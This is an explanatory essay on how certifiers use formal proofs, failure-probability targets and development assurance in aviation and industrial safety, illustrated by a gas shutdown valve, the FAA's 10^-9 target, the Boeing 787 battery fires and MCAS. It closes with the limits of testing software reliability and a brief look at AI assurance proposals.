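# Formal Proof and Probability Targets in Safety and Security Certification, and What AI Regulation Could Take from Them

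## What a certifier decides and what counts as evidence

Certification is the procedure by which an authority decides whether people may use a product that could seriously harm them. Aircraft makers go through it before an airliner carries passengers, and makers of reactors, industrial shutdown equipment and security software go through similar procedures. The certifier has to decide before any accident could show that the decision was wrong, so it relies on evidence such as drawings, calculations, test reports and records of how the engineers worked.

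Two kinds of evidence have special standing because each seems to show directly whether a system is safe. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a machine, that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. A failure estimate is a figure that the certifier can compare with a probability target, which is a numerical limit on how often a defined harmful event may occur, per hour, per demand or per year. Certifiers tend to use proofs and estimates for different parts of a system. For much of the rest, they fall back on rules about how carefully people must design, check and record their work.

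### The parties and the decision

Civil aviation defines the roles most plainly. The applicant is the manufacturer, and the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The American rule, *Issue of type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the applicant to submit the design with test reports and computations showing that it meets the airworthiness requirements. The FAA must then find that the design meets them, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety where it does not. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category, so a design can be rejected even if it meets every written requirement.

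Rules of this sort set what the applicant must achieve but often leave open how to show it. Authorities therefore publish accepted means of compliance, which are methods they have agreed in advance to recognise. In Europe these methods are not binding, as EASA explains in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, but national authorities must presume that an applicant who follows them complies with the law. An applicant who uses another method must demonstrate compliance without that presumption. In the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, similarly offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the rule.

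Any applicant may therefore submit an unusual kind of evidence, such as a proof where competitors submit tests. The applicant wants certification credit for it, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a required objective, so that the applicant may leave other evidence out. A proof that earns no credit only adds expense. A respectable method does not earn credit by itself. In an undated draft circular, *Means of Compliance Considerations*, the FAA said that it approves "the data, not the analytical technique", and that the applicant still has to show that the data are valid.

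### A valve that must close

Suppose a pipe carries gas into a plant, and a valve on the pipe must close when the pressure rises above 70 bar. A small computer reads a pressure sensor ten times a second and sends the valve a "hold open" signal. When the signal stops, a spring closes the valve.

To prove anything about the computer's program, someone first has to write a specification, the exact statement of what a system must do or never do, against which people judge a proof or a test. Here it might run: whenever a reading exceeds 70, the program drops the hold-open signal in that same cycle, and it keeps the signal off until an operator presses reset with the reading back at 70 or below. The program needs one bit of memory, "tripped", which it updates in each cycle k from the reading p and the reset button:

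```
tripped(k) = (p(k) > 70)  or  (tripped(k-1) and not reset(k))
hold(k)    = not tripped(k)
```

The proof is short. If p(k) is above 70, the first half of the top line is true, so the program trips and the signal goes off, whatever happened earlier. If the program had already tripped and nobody presses reset, the second half is true, so by induction it stays tripped through every later cycle until a reset. If the operator presses reset while the pressure is still high, the first half trips it again. These cases cover every possible history of readings. Testing could not cover nearly as many, because a twelve-bit sensor can deliver 4,096 different readings, so one minute of operation already allows 4,096 to the power of 600 sequences.

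Real control programs are far longer, and engineers leave the checking to software. The checking method then needs soundness: it must never declare something proved when it is false of the model. An unsound tool can still be an excellent bug-finder, but its verdict of "proved" is weak evidence for a certifier. (Logicians also use the word for an argument whose premises are true. Two veterans of software assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use it that way.)

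Even a sound method proves results only about the model, and the model of the valve program is incomplete because it treats p as an ordinary number. The floating-point arithmetic in most computers also has a special value called "not a number", which can result from an invalid calculation, such as trying to convert the signal from a dead sensor. Every "greater than" comparison with that value is false. If the program receives it before it has tripped, it keeps holding the valve open, even if the pressure is rising. The proof is correct, but the model omits this value, as well as the possibility that the sensor sticks at 40 bar or the valve has rusted in place.

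The specification can be wrong as well. If the pipe bursts at 65 bar, the proof guarantees only that the system enforces a useless limit. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish requirements, which describe the changes a system should bring about in the world, from specifications, which describe how the system behaves. They regard the assumptions about the surrounding world as often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, their 2024 companion paper, goes further. It states that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to check the implementation against its safety requirements, and that all of them trace back to the requirements themselves.

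That is a sweeping claim and they give no tally behind it, but an older count from industry points the same way. For *Out of control* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the agency's analysts went through 34 control-system incidents. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them and design and implementation of 15%, according to the trade outlet FMLink, in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Thirty-four incidents are not many, and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE maintained in 2003 that its findings still held. If the proportions are even roughly right, a perfect proof of the code removes the smaller share of the trouble. (Writing an exact specification does sometimes expose a mistake in it, a benefit that such a count cannot capture.)

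### How often the parts fail

A failure estimate for the same valve starts from records of similar valves. Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, gathered such records for the valves that cut off pipelines from British offshore platforms. Operators tested each of the 396 valves about twice a year over the seven years studied, or about 5,500 tests in total. The valves failed 68 times, equal to 1.2% of the tests. Norwegian operators had an average failure rate of 2.0% between 2002 and 2013, and the industry's own standard is 1%.

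A figure of this kind is a probability of failure on demand, the usual measure for equipment that sits idle until an emergency. For equipment that works all the time, engineers use a failure rate per hour, according to HSE's *Control systems*. By Goff's estimate, valves like these will fail in about one of every hundred emergencies that require them. The proof did not address how often the valves fail, and the estimate is not evidence that the program has the right logic.

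The 1.2% is also less certain than it looks. Goff took the number of valves from a database last updated in 2003 and had to assume the number of tests. Only 22 of the 29 operators answered his survey, and their answers covered 117 of the 179 incidents on file. With 68 failures, chance alone would leave the true rate between roughly 0.9% and 1.6%. But if the missing incidents included test failures in the same proportion as the others, the rate rises to about 1.9%. The gap in the records matters more here than the statistical error that textbooks teach engineers to calculate. Operators had also returned 29 of the failed valves to service after only working them back and forth or lubricating them, so a calculation that assumes a proper repair after each failed test would overstate the reliability of these valves.

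It also matters which kind of failure Goff was counting, because reliability engineers distinguish two. A random hardware failure is a breakdown from wear or chance, and engineers can estimate its rate from data on many similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. The International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia makes much the same distinction, between physical faults that occur randomly in time and errors in specification and design. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies software faults as systematic.

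The not-a-number fault shows why the distinction matters. Software does not wear out. Every copy of the program contains the fault, so replacing the computer does not remove it. How often it causes harm depends on how often a sensor fails at a bad moment, which cannot be estimated from a count of worn valves. Goff's data include both kinds of failure. Corrosion and sticking head the list of immediate causes after the operators' answers, but poor design of the plant or process contributed to 22 incidents, and those were not random in the way a random-failure calculation assumes.

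### Two valves, or one

An obvious remedy for an unreliable valve is to add a second one. If each fails on 1.2% of demands and the failures are independent, both fail together on 0.012 × 0.012 of demands, or about one in 7,000, compared with about one in 83 for a single valve. Almost all of this improvement depends on the assumption that the failures are independent.

Suppose instead, for illustration, that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves at once. These shared causes alone contribute 0.1 × 0.012, and the chance that both valves fail rises to about one in 760, nine times what it would be if they failed independently. Engineers call this common-cause failure, where one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* describes a valve that stayed open after the rods retaining its closing spring apparently corroded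 and the spring came off. Inspectors then found other valves at risk of the same failure. A second, identical valve from the same supplier, exposed to the same salt water, might have added very little protection.

The FAA counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. The failures of two valves with the same weak rods would therefore count as one. The FAA tells applicants to assume that single failures will happen, however improbable, and to make sure that none is catastrophic. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* similarly treats a layer of protection in a process plant as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no common cause could defeat it together with another layer.

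This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, which requires several successive protections so that safety does not depend on any single protection or estimate. For the gas pipe, a sensible extra layer would be a mechanical relief valve, with no computer in it, that vents the gas at some higher pressure. HSE recommends this kind of diverse technology. The not-a-number fault cannot affect a relief valve, though a careless maintenance crew can still neglect both devices. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diversity almost certainly makes a system safer, but that it is very hard to say by how much.

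### Certifying the work

Many systems are too large to prove as a whole, and there are no failure statistics for the mistakes in them, so authorities look at how the developers worked. The FAA's term is development assurance, which covers all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. In 1998 an FAA advisory group worried that the techniques used for simple, conventional systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones, particularly those built on software. Development assurance was among the techniques that the FAA and manufacturers introduced for such systems.

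For the valve program, it would mean that the team writes down each requirement and traces it to the code that implements it, someone other than the programmer reviews that code, testers exercise every branch, and the team records which version was installed on which computer. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more of this work the authority requires, and the more independent it expects the checkers to be from the developers. Aviation grades these demands using assurance levels from A to E.

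The certifier ultimately endorses the way the program was developed, without a theorem about the program or a measured failure rate for it. The certifier infers from careful development that the program will rarely fail. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that careful development justifies confidence that the system contains few or no faults, and that a system with few faults should seldom fail. That confidence is a judgment. An assessor who is 95% sure that the process worked is allowing a 5% chance that faults remain.

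The aircraft record supports the approach, since it was achieved with methods that Bloomfield and Rushby call quite elementary: mostly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. We can't tell from the record which of these practices are effective, because aircraft developers use them all together and install the resulting software in aircraft with many backup systems.

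The usual way to combine such different evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the gas pipe, the top claim might be that overpressure will burst it no more often than an agreed rate. That claim depends on several others. Pipe engineers have to justify the 70-bar limit. The proof supports the claim that the program enforces the limit, test records support the claim about the valve, and development records support claims about whatever the proof left out, including the software that converts the sensor's signal. Someone must also argue that the relief valve is independent of the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby want two judgments from the finished safety case: how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that answer. They also want reviewers to challenge the case before the authority decides whether to let the system operate.

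People who want assurance for AI systems have begun to cite these older safety-critical industries as precedent. Some researchers propose "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a verifier checks a system against a formal safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Others would have developers produce calibrated estimates of harm, meaning probabilities that match how often the harm occurs, and keep them under a ceiling. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from those industries, call the guaranteed-safe proposals speculative. Their outline of conventional safety engineering has eight steps, and they find only three in the proposals. The missing steps include hazard analysis, validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and the most prone to failure. They also have doubts about learned systems in general, because conventional assurance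 depends on a detailed understanding of how a system works, and nobody yet has that for a large trained model.

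## The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The best-known probability target in safety certification comes from civil aviation. A failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Nobody can run a test that long, so manufacturers use calculations to show that they meet the target. Regulators derived the target itself by fairly rough division.

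### Where the number came from

When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the chance of a severe accident from any cause at about one in a million per flight hour. According to the history appended to the FAA's 2024 circular, they guessed that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. The Concorde standard therefore allowed one accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, from all catastrophic system failures together, and set no figure for any individual failure.

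A shared budget is awkward to enforce. Engineers working on the brakes cannot know how much of it the autopilot has already used, and the regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard just to check the total. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share. (A failure condition is a defined harmful state of the aircraft, whichever faults produce it.)

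```
severe accidents from all causes      10⁻⁶ per flight hour
share due to systems (one tenth)      10⁻⁷
share of one condition out of 100     10⁻⁹
```

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the trade magazine Vertical, gives a slightly different derivation. It starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, takes a tenth of that, and then lowers the resulting four per ten million hours to one, because a safety objective should improve on the present. The two accounts differ by a factor of four at the start but reach the same number, which suggests that the number is not very precise.

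The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is the weakest step in the derivation. The FAA requires each condition to meet the target but sets no numerical ceiling on their sum, so an aircraft with 300 conditions exactly at the limit would comply with three times the total risk originally allowed. The FAA justifies the target by service experience rather than by its derivation. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft certified with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have been acceptably safe in service. That record is decent evidence that the combination works, but little evidence of how much the number contributes.

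### The scale of severity

The 10⁻⁹ figure is the top of a scale on which the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. The FAA sets the scale out as follows, in average probability per flight hour:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) |
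| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA allows some margin above these limits because data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. A calculated result may exceed the limit by a factor of two for a major condition and by a factor of three for a hazardous or catastrophic one, so a catastrophic condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. The FAA may accept more in individual cases.

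The scale also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A condition at the limit would then occur 0.075 times on average, which is roughly consistent with that definition. A hundred such conditions would produce an average of 7.5 catastrophes. This arithmetic supports the FAA's statement that the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

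The average covers the entire fleet over its life, so an applicant could make a failure that matters only during landing look rarer by dividing its probability per flight by ten hours on a ten-hour flight. To prevent this, the FAA has the applicant divide by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

### From hazards to a number

Showing compliance begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or misbehaved, and assign each resulting failure condition to a row of the table. They do this mostly by judgment, before much of the design exists. The row determines how rare the failure has to be and sets the development assurance level. That level has to address software mistakes, because engineers don't assign them a failure rate in the calculation.

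The FAA expects more analysis for more severe failure conditions. A review of the design and installation is normally enough for a minor condition, while a hazardous or catastrophic one usually requires a detailed analysis that combines numbers with judgment. For very simple, conventional installations, however, an applicant can sometimes meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement without calculating anything, because experienced engineers may conclude from redundancy, separation and the technology's record that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

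Where a calculation is necessary, engineers usually work both from the components up and from the failure condition down. They determine how each component can fail, how often, and with what effect. They also draw a fault tree, which traces the failure condition down to every combination of smaller failures that could cause it. They use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations sufficient to cause the condition.

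The probability of each basic failure depends on its rate and how long it has had to occur. If a part fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it fails within t hours is 1 − exp(−λt), which is very nearly λt when the result is small. The engineer multiplies the probabilities within each combination, adds the results and divides by the length of an average flight.

The FAA's worked example has seven combinations of failures and an average flight of 2.5 hours. Failures marked A are active, meaning they occur during the flight and are apparent. Those marked L are latent, meaning nobody notices them when they happen.

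| Combination, with the probability of each failure | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| A001 (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) and L001 (4 × 10⁻³) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A002 (5 × 10⁻⁵) and L003 (10⁻⁵) | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A004 (2.5 × 10⁻⁵) and L003 (10⁻⁵) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A004 (2.5 × 10⁻⁵) and L005 (10⁻⁵) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A002 (5 × 10⁻⁵) and A005 (2.5 × 10⁻⁶) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A003 (1.625 × 10⁻⁶) and L004 (10⁻⁶) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
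| A002 (5 × 10⁻⁵), L001 (4 × 10⁻³) and L002 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 gives 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is just below the target even without the factor of three, but the design still fails because of its latent failures.

### Failures that nobody notices

A backup can fail without the crew noticing, and they may then fly for weeks without its protection. The probability that it has failed grows until someone checks it. In the example, L001 fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed is 4 × 10⁻³ by the end of that interval.

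The FAA gives a simpler case to show how the pieces should balance. Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures, one latent and one active. If the chance that the latent failure is already present is one in a thousand, the active failure may occur about once in a million hours:

```
1/1000 × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour
```

If the active failure is ten times more frequent, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent one must be ten times less likely to be present, at 10⁻⁴.

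Multiplication alone would also allow much more lopsided designs. A part that fails once every thousand hours could pass if its backup had only a one-in-a-million chance of having failed unnoticed. But on any aircraft where the backup had failed, one fairly ordinary failure would cause a catastrophe. The rule therefore adds two limits for catastrophes that need just two failures, one of them latent for more than one flight. The probability of the latent failure must not exceed 1/1000. If the latent failure has already happened, the remaining active failures must together occur no more often than about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

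The worked example breaks both limits. The probability of L001 is four times the 1/1000 limit, so mechanics would have to check it every 250 hours to comply. Once L003 has failed, either A002 or A004 is enough to cause the catastrophe, and their combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour exceeds the other limit. An applicant may rely on the two limits only after showing that it could not practicably add a monitor or another layer of redundancy, so it must try to remove the hidden failure before estimating its probability.

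### What the multiplication leaves out

Every multiplication in the table assumes that failures are independent, as the calculation for the two valves did, so the FAA expects separate studies that look for connections between failures. A zonal analysis examines which parts are close together, for instance whether a leaking pipe could soak the wiring of both channels. A particular-risk analysis covers events outside the system, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. A common-mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

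These studies can matter more than the fault tree. If a single shared cause in the worked example occurred once in a hundred million hours, it would add 10⁻⁸ per hour, over ten times the total from all seven combinations. It would also fall under the ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA allows an exception only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur, and applicants may not use probabilities to argue this. The ban predates its current wording. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA already told applicants to assume the failure of any single element, and it went further by asking that such a failure not even significantly reduce the aircraft's capability.

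The calculation also uses probabilities for weather and flying conditions, and some of the accepted figures are imprecise. The FAA lists two figures for the chance that a flight runs into conditions requiring a stall warning: one in a hundred, from service observation, and four in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They differ by a factor of 2,500, and applicants may use the listed values without further justification. The choice between them could easily determine whether a stall-warning system meets its target.

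When a hazard is rare, even a weak safeguard can also meet the numerical target, but the FAA does not accept it on that basis. For example, the accepted rate of cargo fires is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, so the fire protection could be out of action 3% of the time and the combined figure would still be about 10⁻⁹. Under the FAA's approach, if the protection has no backup, any single failure that disables it should meet the requirements for a major condition.

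The FAA applies numerical probability targets only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as worn pumps. A calculation that meets the 10⁻⁹ target is not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur. The agency does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, although nuclear risk models include estimates of operator error.

### The 787 battery

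The Boeing 787 is an unusually clean test of this kind of calculation because both the prediction and the outcome are on record. In 2004, Boeing planned to use lithium-ion batteries as the aircraft's main battery and as the battery for its auxiliary power unit, the small engine that supplies power on the ground. No large airliner had carried permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries before. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructed the safety assessment in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

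Boeing's hazard assessment classified battery venting with smoke and fire as catastrophic, and venting without fire as hazardous. Boeing therefore required the probability of a smoke or gas release to be below 10⁻⁷. Its analysis found overcharging to be the only known cause of fire, so Boeing added protections to make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. Boeing accepted that a short circuit inside a cell could make that cell vent, but assumed that this would not spread to other cells or cause a fire.

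The failure rate came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service and knew of no failures. Boeing used this record to estimate that cell venting would occur about once in 10 million flight hours.

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later another vented in flight over Japan and forced an emergency landing. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

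```
predicted:  1 / 10,000,000 hours  =  1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
observed:   2 / 52,000 hours      =  3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
ratio:      about 385
```

Two events are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but bad luck is a poor explanation for them. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more events in that time was about one in 74,000. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is nearly fifty times the prediction. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the second incident, later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate. The board judged the original calculation "probably inappropriate".

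The NTSB acknowledged that the statistical method was normal practice. A large number of cells without a failure can support a very low failure rate if the new cells operate under similar conditions. GS Yuasa treated industrial and aircraft use as similar, but the investigators found no documented comparison of the loads and environments. Altitude changes, for example, would stress only the aircraft cells. The industrial cells' record, even if accurate, may therefore have been weak evidence of how Boeing's battery would perform.

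The assumption that a failure in one cell would not spread to the others was just as important, and it rested largely on one test. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell of a pre-production battery, and the cells around it got hotter without venting. But the battery was below its maximum operating temperature and lacked the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. All eight cells failed in the Boston battery, and when Japanese investigators later repeated the nail test on grounded batteries, the failure spread to other cells both times.

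The failure that Boeing had labelled catastrophic happened in a way its analysis had not covered, so a more precise estimate of the overcharging risk would not have helped. In its summary, *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the NTSB traced the incident to Boeing's failure to include design requirements against the worst effects of an internal short circuit. FAA engineers, and Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA, had missed this gap in their reviews.

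After the FAA grounded the American fleet, Boeing modified the battery and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure keeps the aircraft safe even if the whole battery burns. This is the older fail-safe approach to design, which does not depend on a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

Boeing was working from a draft revision of the FAA's circular, published for comment in 2003, which already advised extra conservatism wherever an applicant could not justify critical data or assumptions. The incident therefore cannot be blamed simply on missing guidance. The NTSB concluded that Boeing should have followed that advice by considering a failure that spread from cell to cell. The FAA issued a revised circular with much the same advice in 2024.

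### MCAS and the pilots who were supposed to correct it

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a problem in the first step, the classification of hazards. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight-control function that can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated when it should not have on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and everyone aboard both aircraft died.

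Boeing's hazard assessments assumed that pilots would recognise unintended MCAS operation and respond to it in a certain way. The accident crews did not respond as assumed, according to an NTSB statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB announcement that the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once. He added that the agency was examining the certification assumptions and was not analysing the pilots' actions.

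Assumptions about how pilots will respond can change the permitted failure rate. If pilots can be trusted to correct a malfunction easily, it may count as major, and the permitted rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they cannot, the same malfunction may be catastrophic. The permitted rate then drops by a factor of 10,000, to about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and no single failure is allowed to cause the condition. A judgment about pilots, made before any fault tree is drawn, can therefore determine how much redundancy a system needs.

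FAA guidance at the time let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts, as AIN reported in *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB's recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) included better methods for validating such assumptions.

The FAA says that its 2024 circular carries out an instruction in Congress's 2020 certification reform act to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. An applicant that relies on crew action should now verify that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The applicant should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at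 all. If the necessary action is not realistic, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The circular states that crew action should not replace proper system design.

The new text says little about multiple alerts, the point that most concerned the NTSB. It notes that the number of failure conditions may influence how the crew performs, and that complex situations may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. It also keeps a generous provision that lets the analysis treat the corrective action as accomplished if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, which means assigning the pilots a success probability of one.

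## Why aircraft software is given no failure probability

An aircraft maker's fault tree includes a failure rate for each pump and sensor, but none for mistakes in the software that controls them. Engineers could measure such a rate by running the program under realistic conditions and counting its failures, but supporting a figure like 10⁻⁹ per hour would take far longer than anyone can wait.

### The length of a convincing test

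The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is exp(−λn), and a program with a higher rate has an even smaller chance. A tester who wants to claim with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below λ must therefore continue until that chance is no larger than α:

```
exp(−λn) ≤ α,   so   n ≥ −ln(α) / λ

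10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence:  4.6 billion hours  (about 525,000 years)
10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence:  3.0 billion hours  (about 342,000 years)
```

If the program fails once, the hours required for 99% confidence rise to about 6.6 billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that if engineers then fix the fault, they have a different program and normally have to start counting again.

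Several test rigs can share the hours, but a thousand of them would still need about 525 years. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, thought that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Even if all 27,012 commercial jets that Daniels and Tudor count in service ran the same software for 3,000 hours a year, they would take 57 years to accumulate 4.6 billion hours. Sharing the hours also weakens the test, because a million copies that each run for one hour cannot reveal a fault that appears in the second hour.

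Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli consider a program that must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If it handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls typically do, it may fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, a real-time test would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. A program with the same target that handled one input a day would take only 1.3 years on average to produce one if a simulator could run each test in a tenth of a second.

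Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion about the limits of testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation reproduces the program's real operating conditions and whether the checking software correctly separates right answers from wrong ones.

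### What earlier evidence can add

Developers have some evidence of reliability before the final test because they have already found and fixed bugs. Statisticians can extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures, but each further improvement takes more testing. For a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini report that total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

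Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six bug fixes. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would reach the aviation target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

A tester might also start with good reasons to trust the program. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a problem in Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an earlier belief. For an observer with no earlier belief about the failure rate, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

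```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. Any stronger conclusion has to come from what the observer believed before the test. An observer who expects a million hours of safe running after a thousand-hour test must essentially have expected them before the test began.

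The development method's past successes could justify some of that belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes in twenty projects, the next product would still have a 4.5% chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, since a new project may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

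Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful. They argue that if careful development makes an assessor 95% confident that the software has no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A test ten times shorter would still take many thousands of years, so they combine this argument with gradual deployment. A new aircraft type flies perhaps only 100,000 hours in its first year, and a 10,000-hour test could support that. Each year of safe flying then supports a larger number of hours the next year.

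The weakness is the 95% figure, because anyone who accepts it already believes, before any testing, that the chance of a software failure over the fleet's whole life is at most 5%. Ten thousand hours without a failure would not show whether the assessor should have said 80%. Gradual deployment also exposes the earliest passengers to more risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

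### Three versions of one program

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by adding backups, and they have tried the same with software. Separate teams write three versions from one specification, and the aircraft uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. They calculate that if the versions failed independently, two would fail on the same input about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Otherwise, the hourly probability of such a failure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², so the three separate failure rates would not be enough to estimate the system's reliability.

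Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in 1986, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and other experiments confirmed their finding. Part of the reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

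Using the same data, Hatton estimated in 1997 that a majority vote among three different versions still improved reliability by a factor of five to nine. This gain is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold improvements that would be possible if the versions failed independently.

Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing the three versions together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures would then be hundreds of times more frequent than if the versions failed independently, but a test could easily run for a century without revealing one. Using separate teams also does not protect against errors in the specification, because all the teams work from it.

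### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers go further and argue that failure rates make no sense for software. A program either meets its specification or does not, so Daniels and Tudor would give its reliability as one or zero. Butler and Finelli agree that software is correct or incorrect from the start, but they think it can still have a failure rate, because inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world and a faulty program fails whenever it receives one that triggers a fault. The two sides disagree less than it seems. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Littlewood (2015) replied "Exactly" to Tudor's remark that the environment is random rather than the software.

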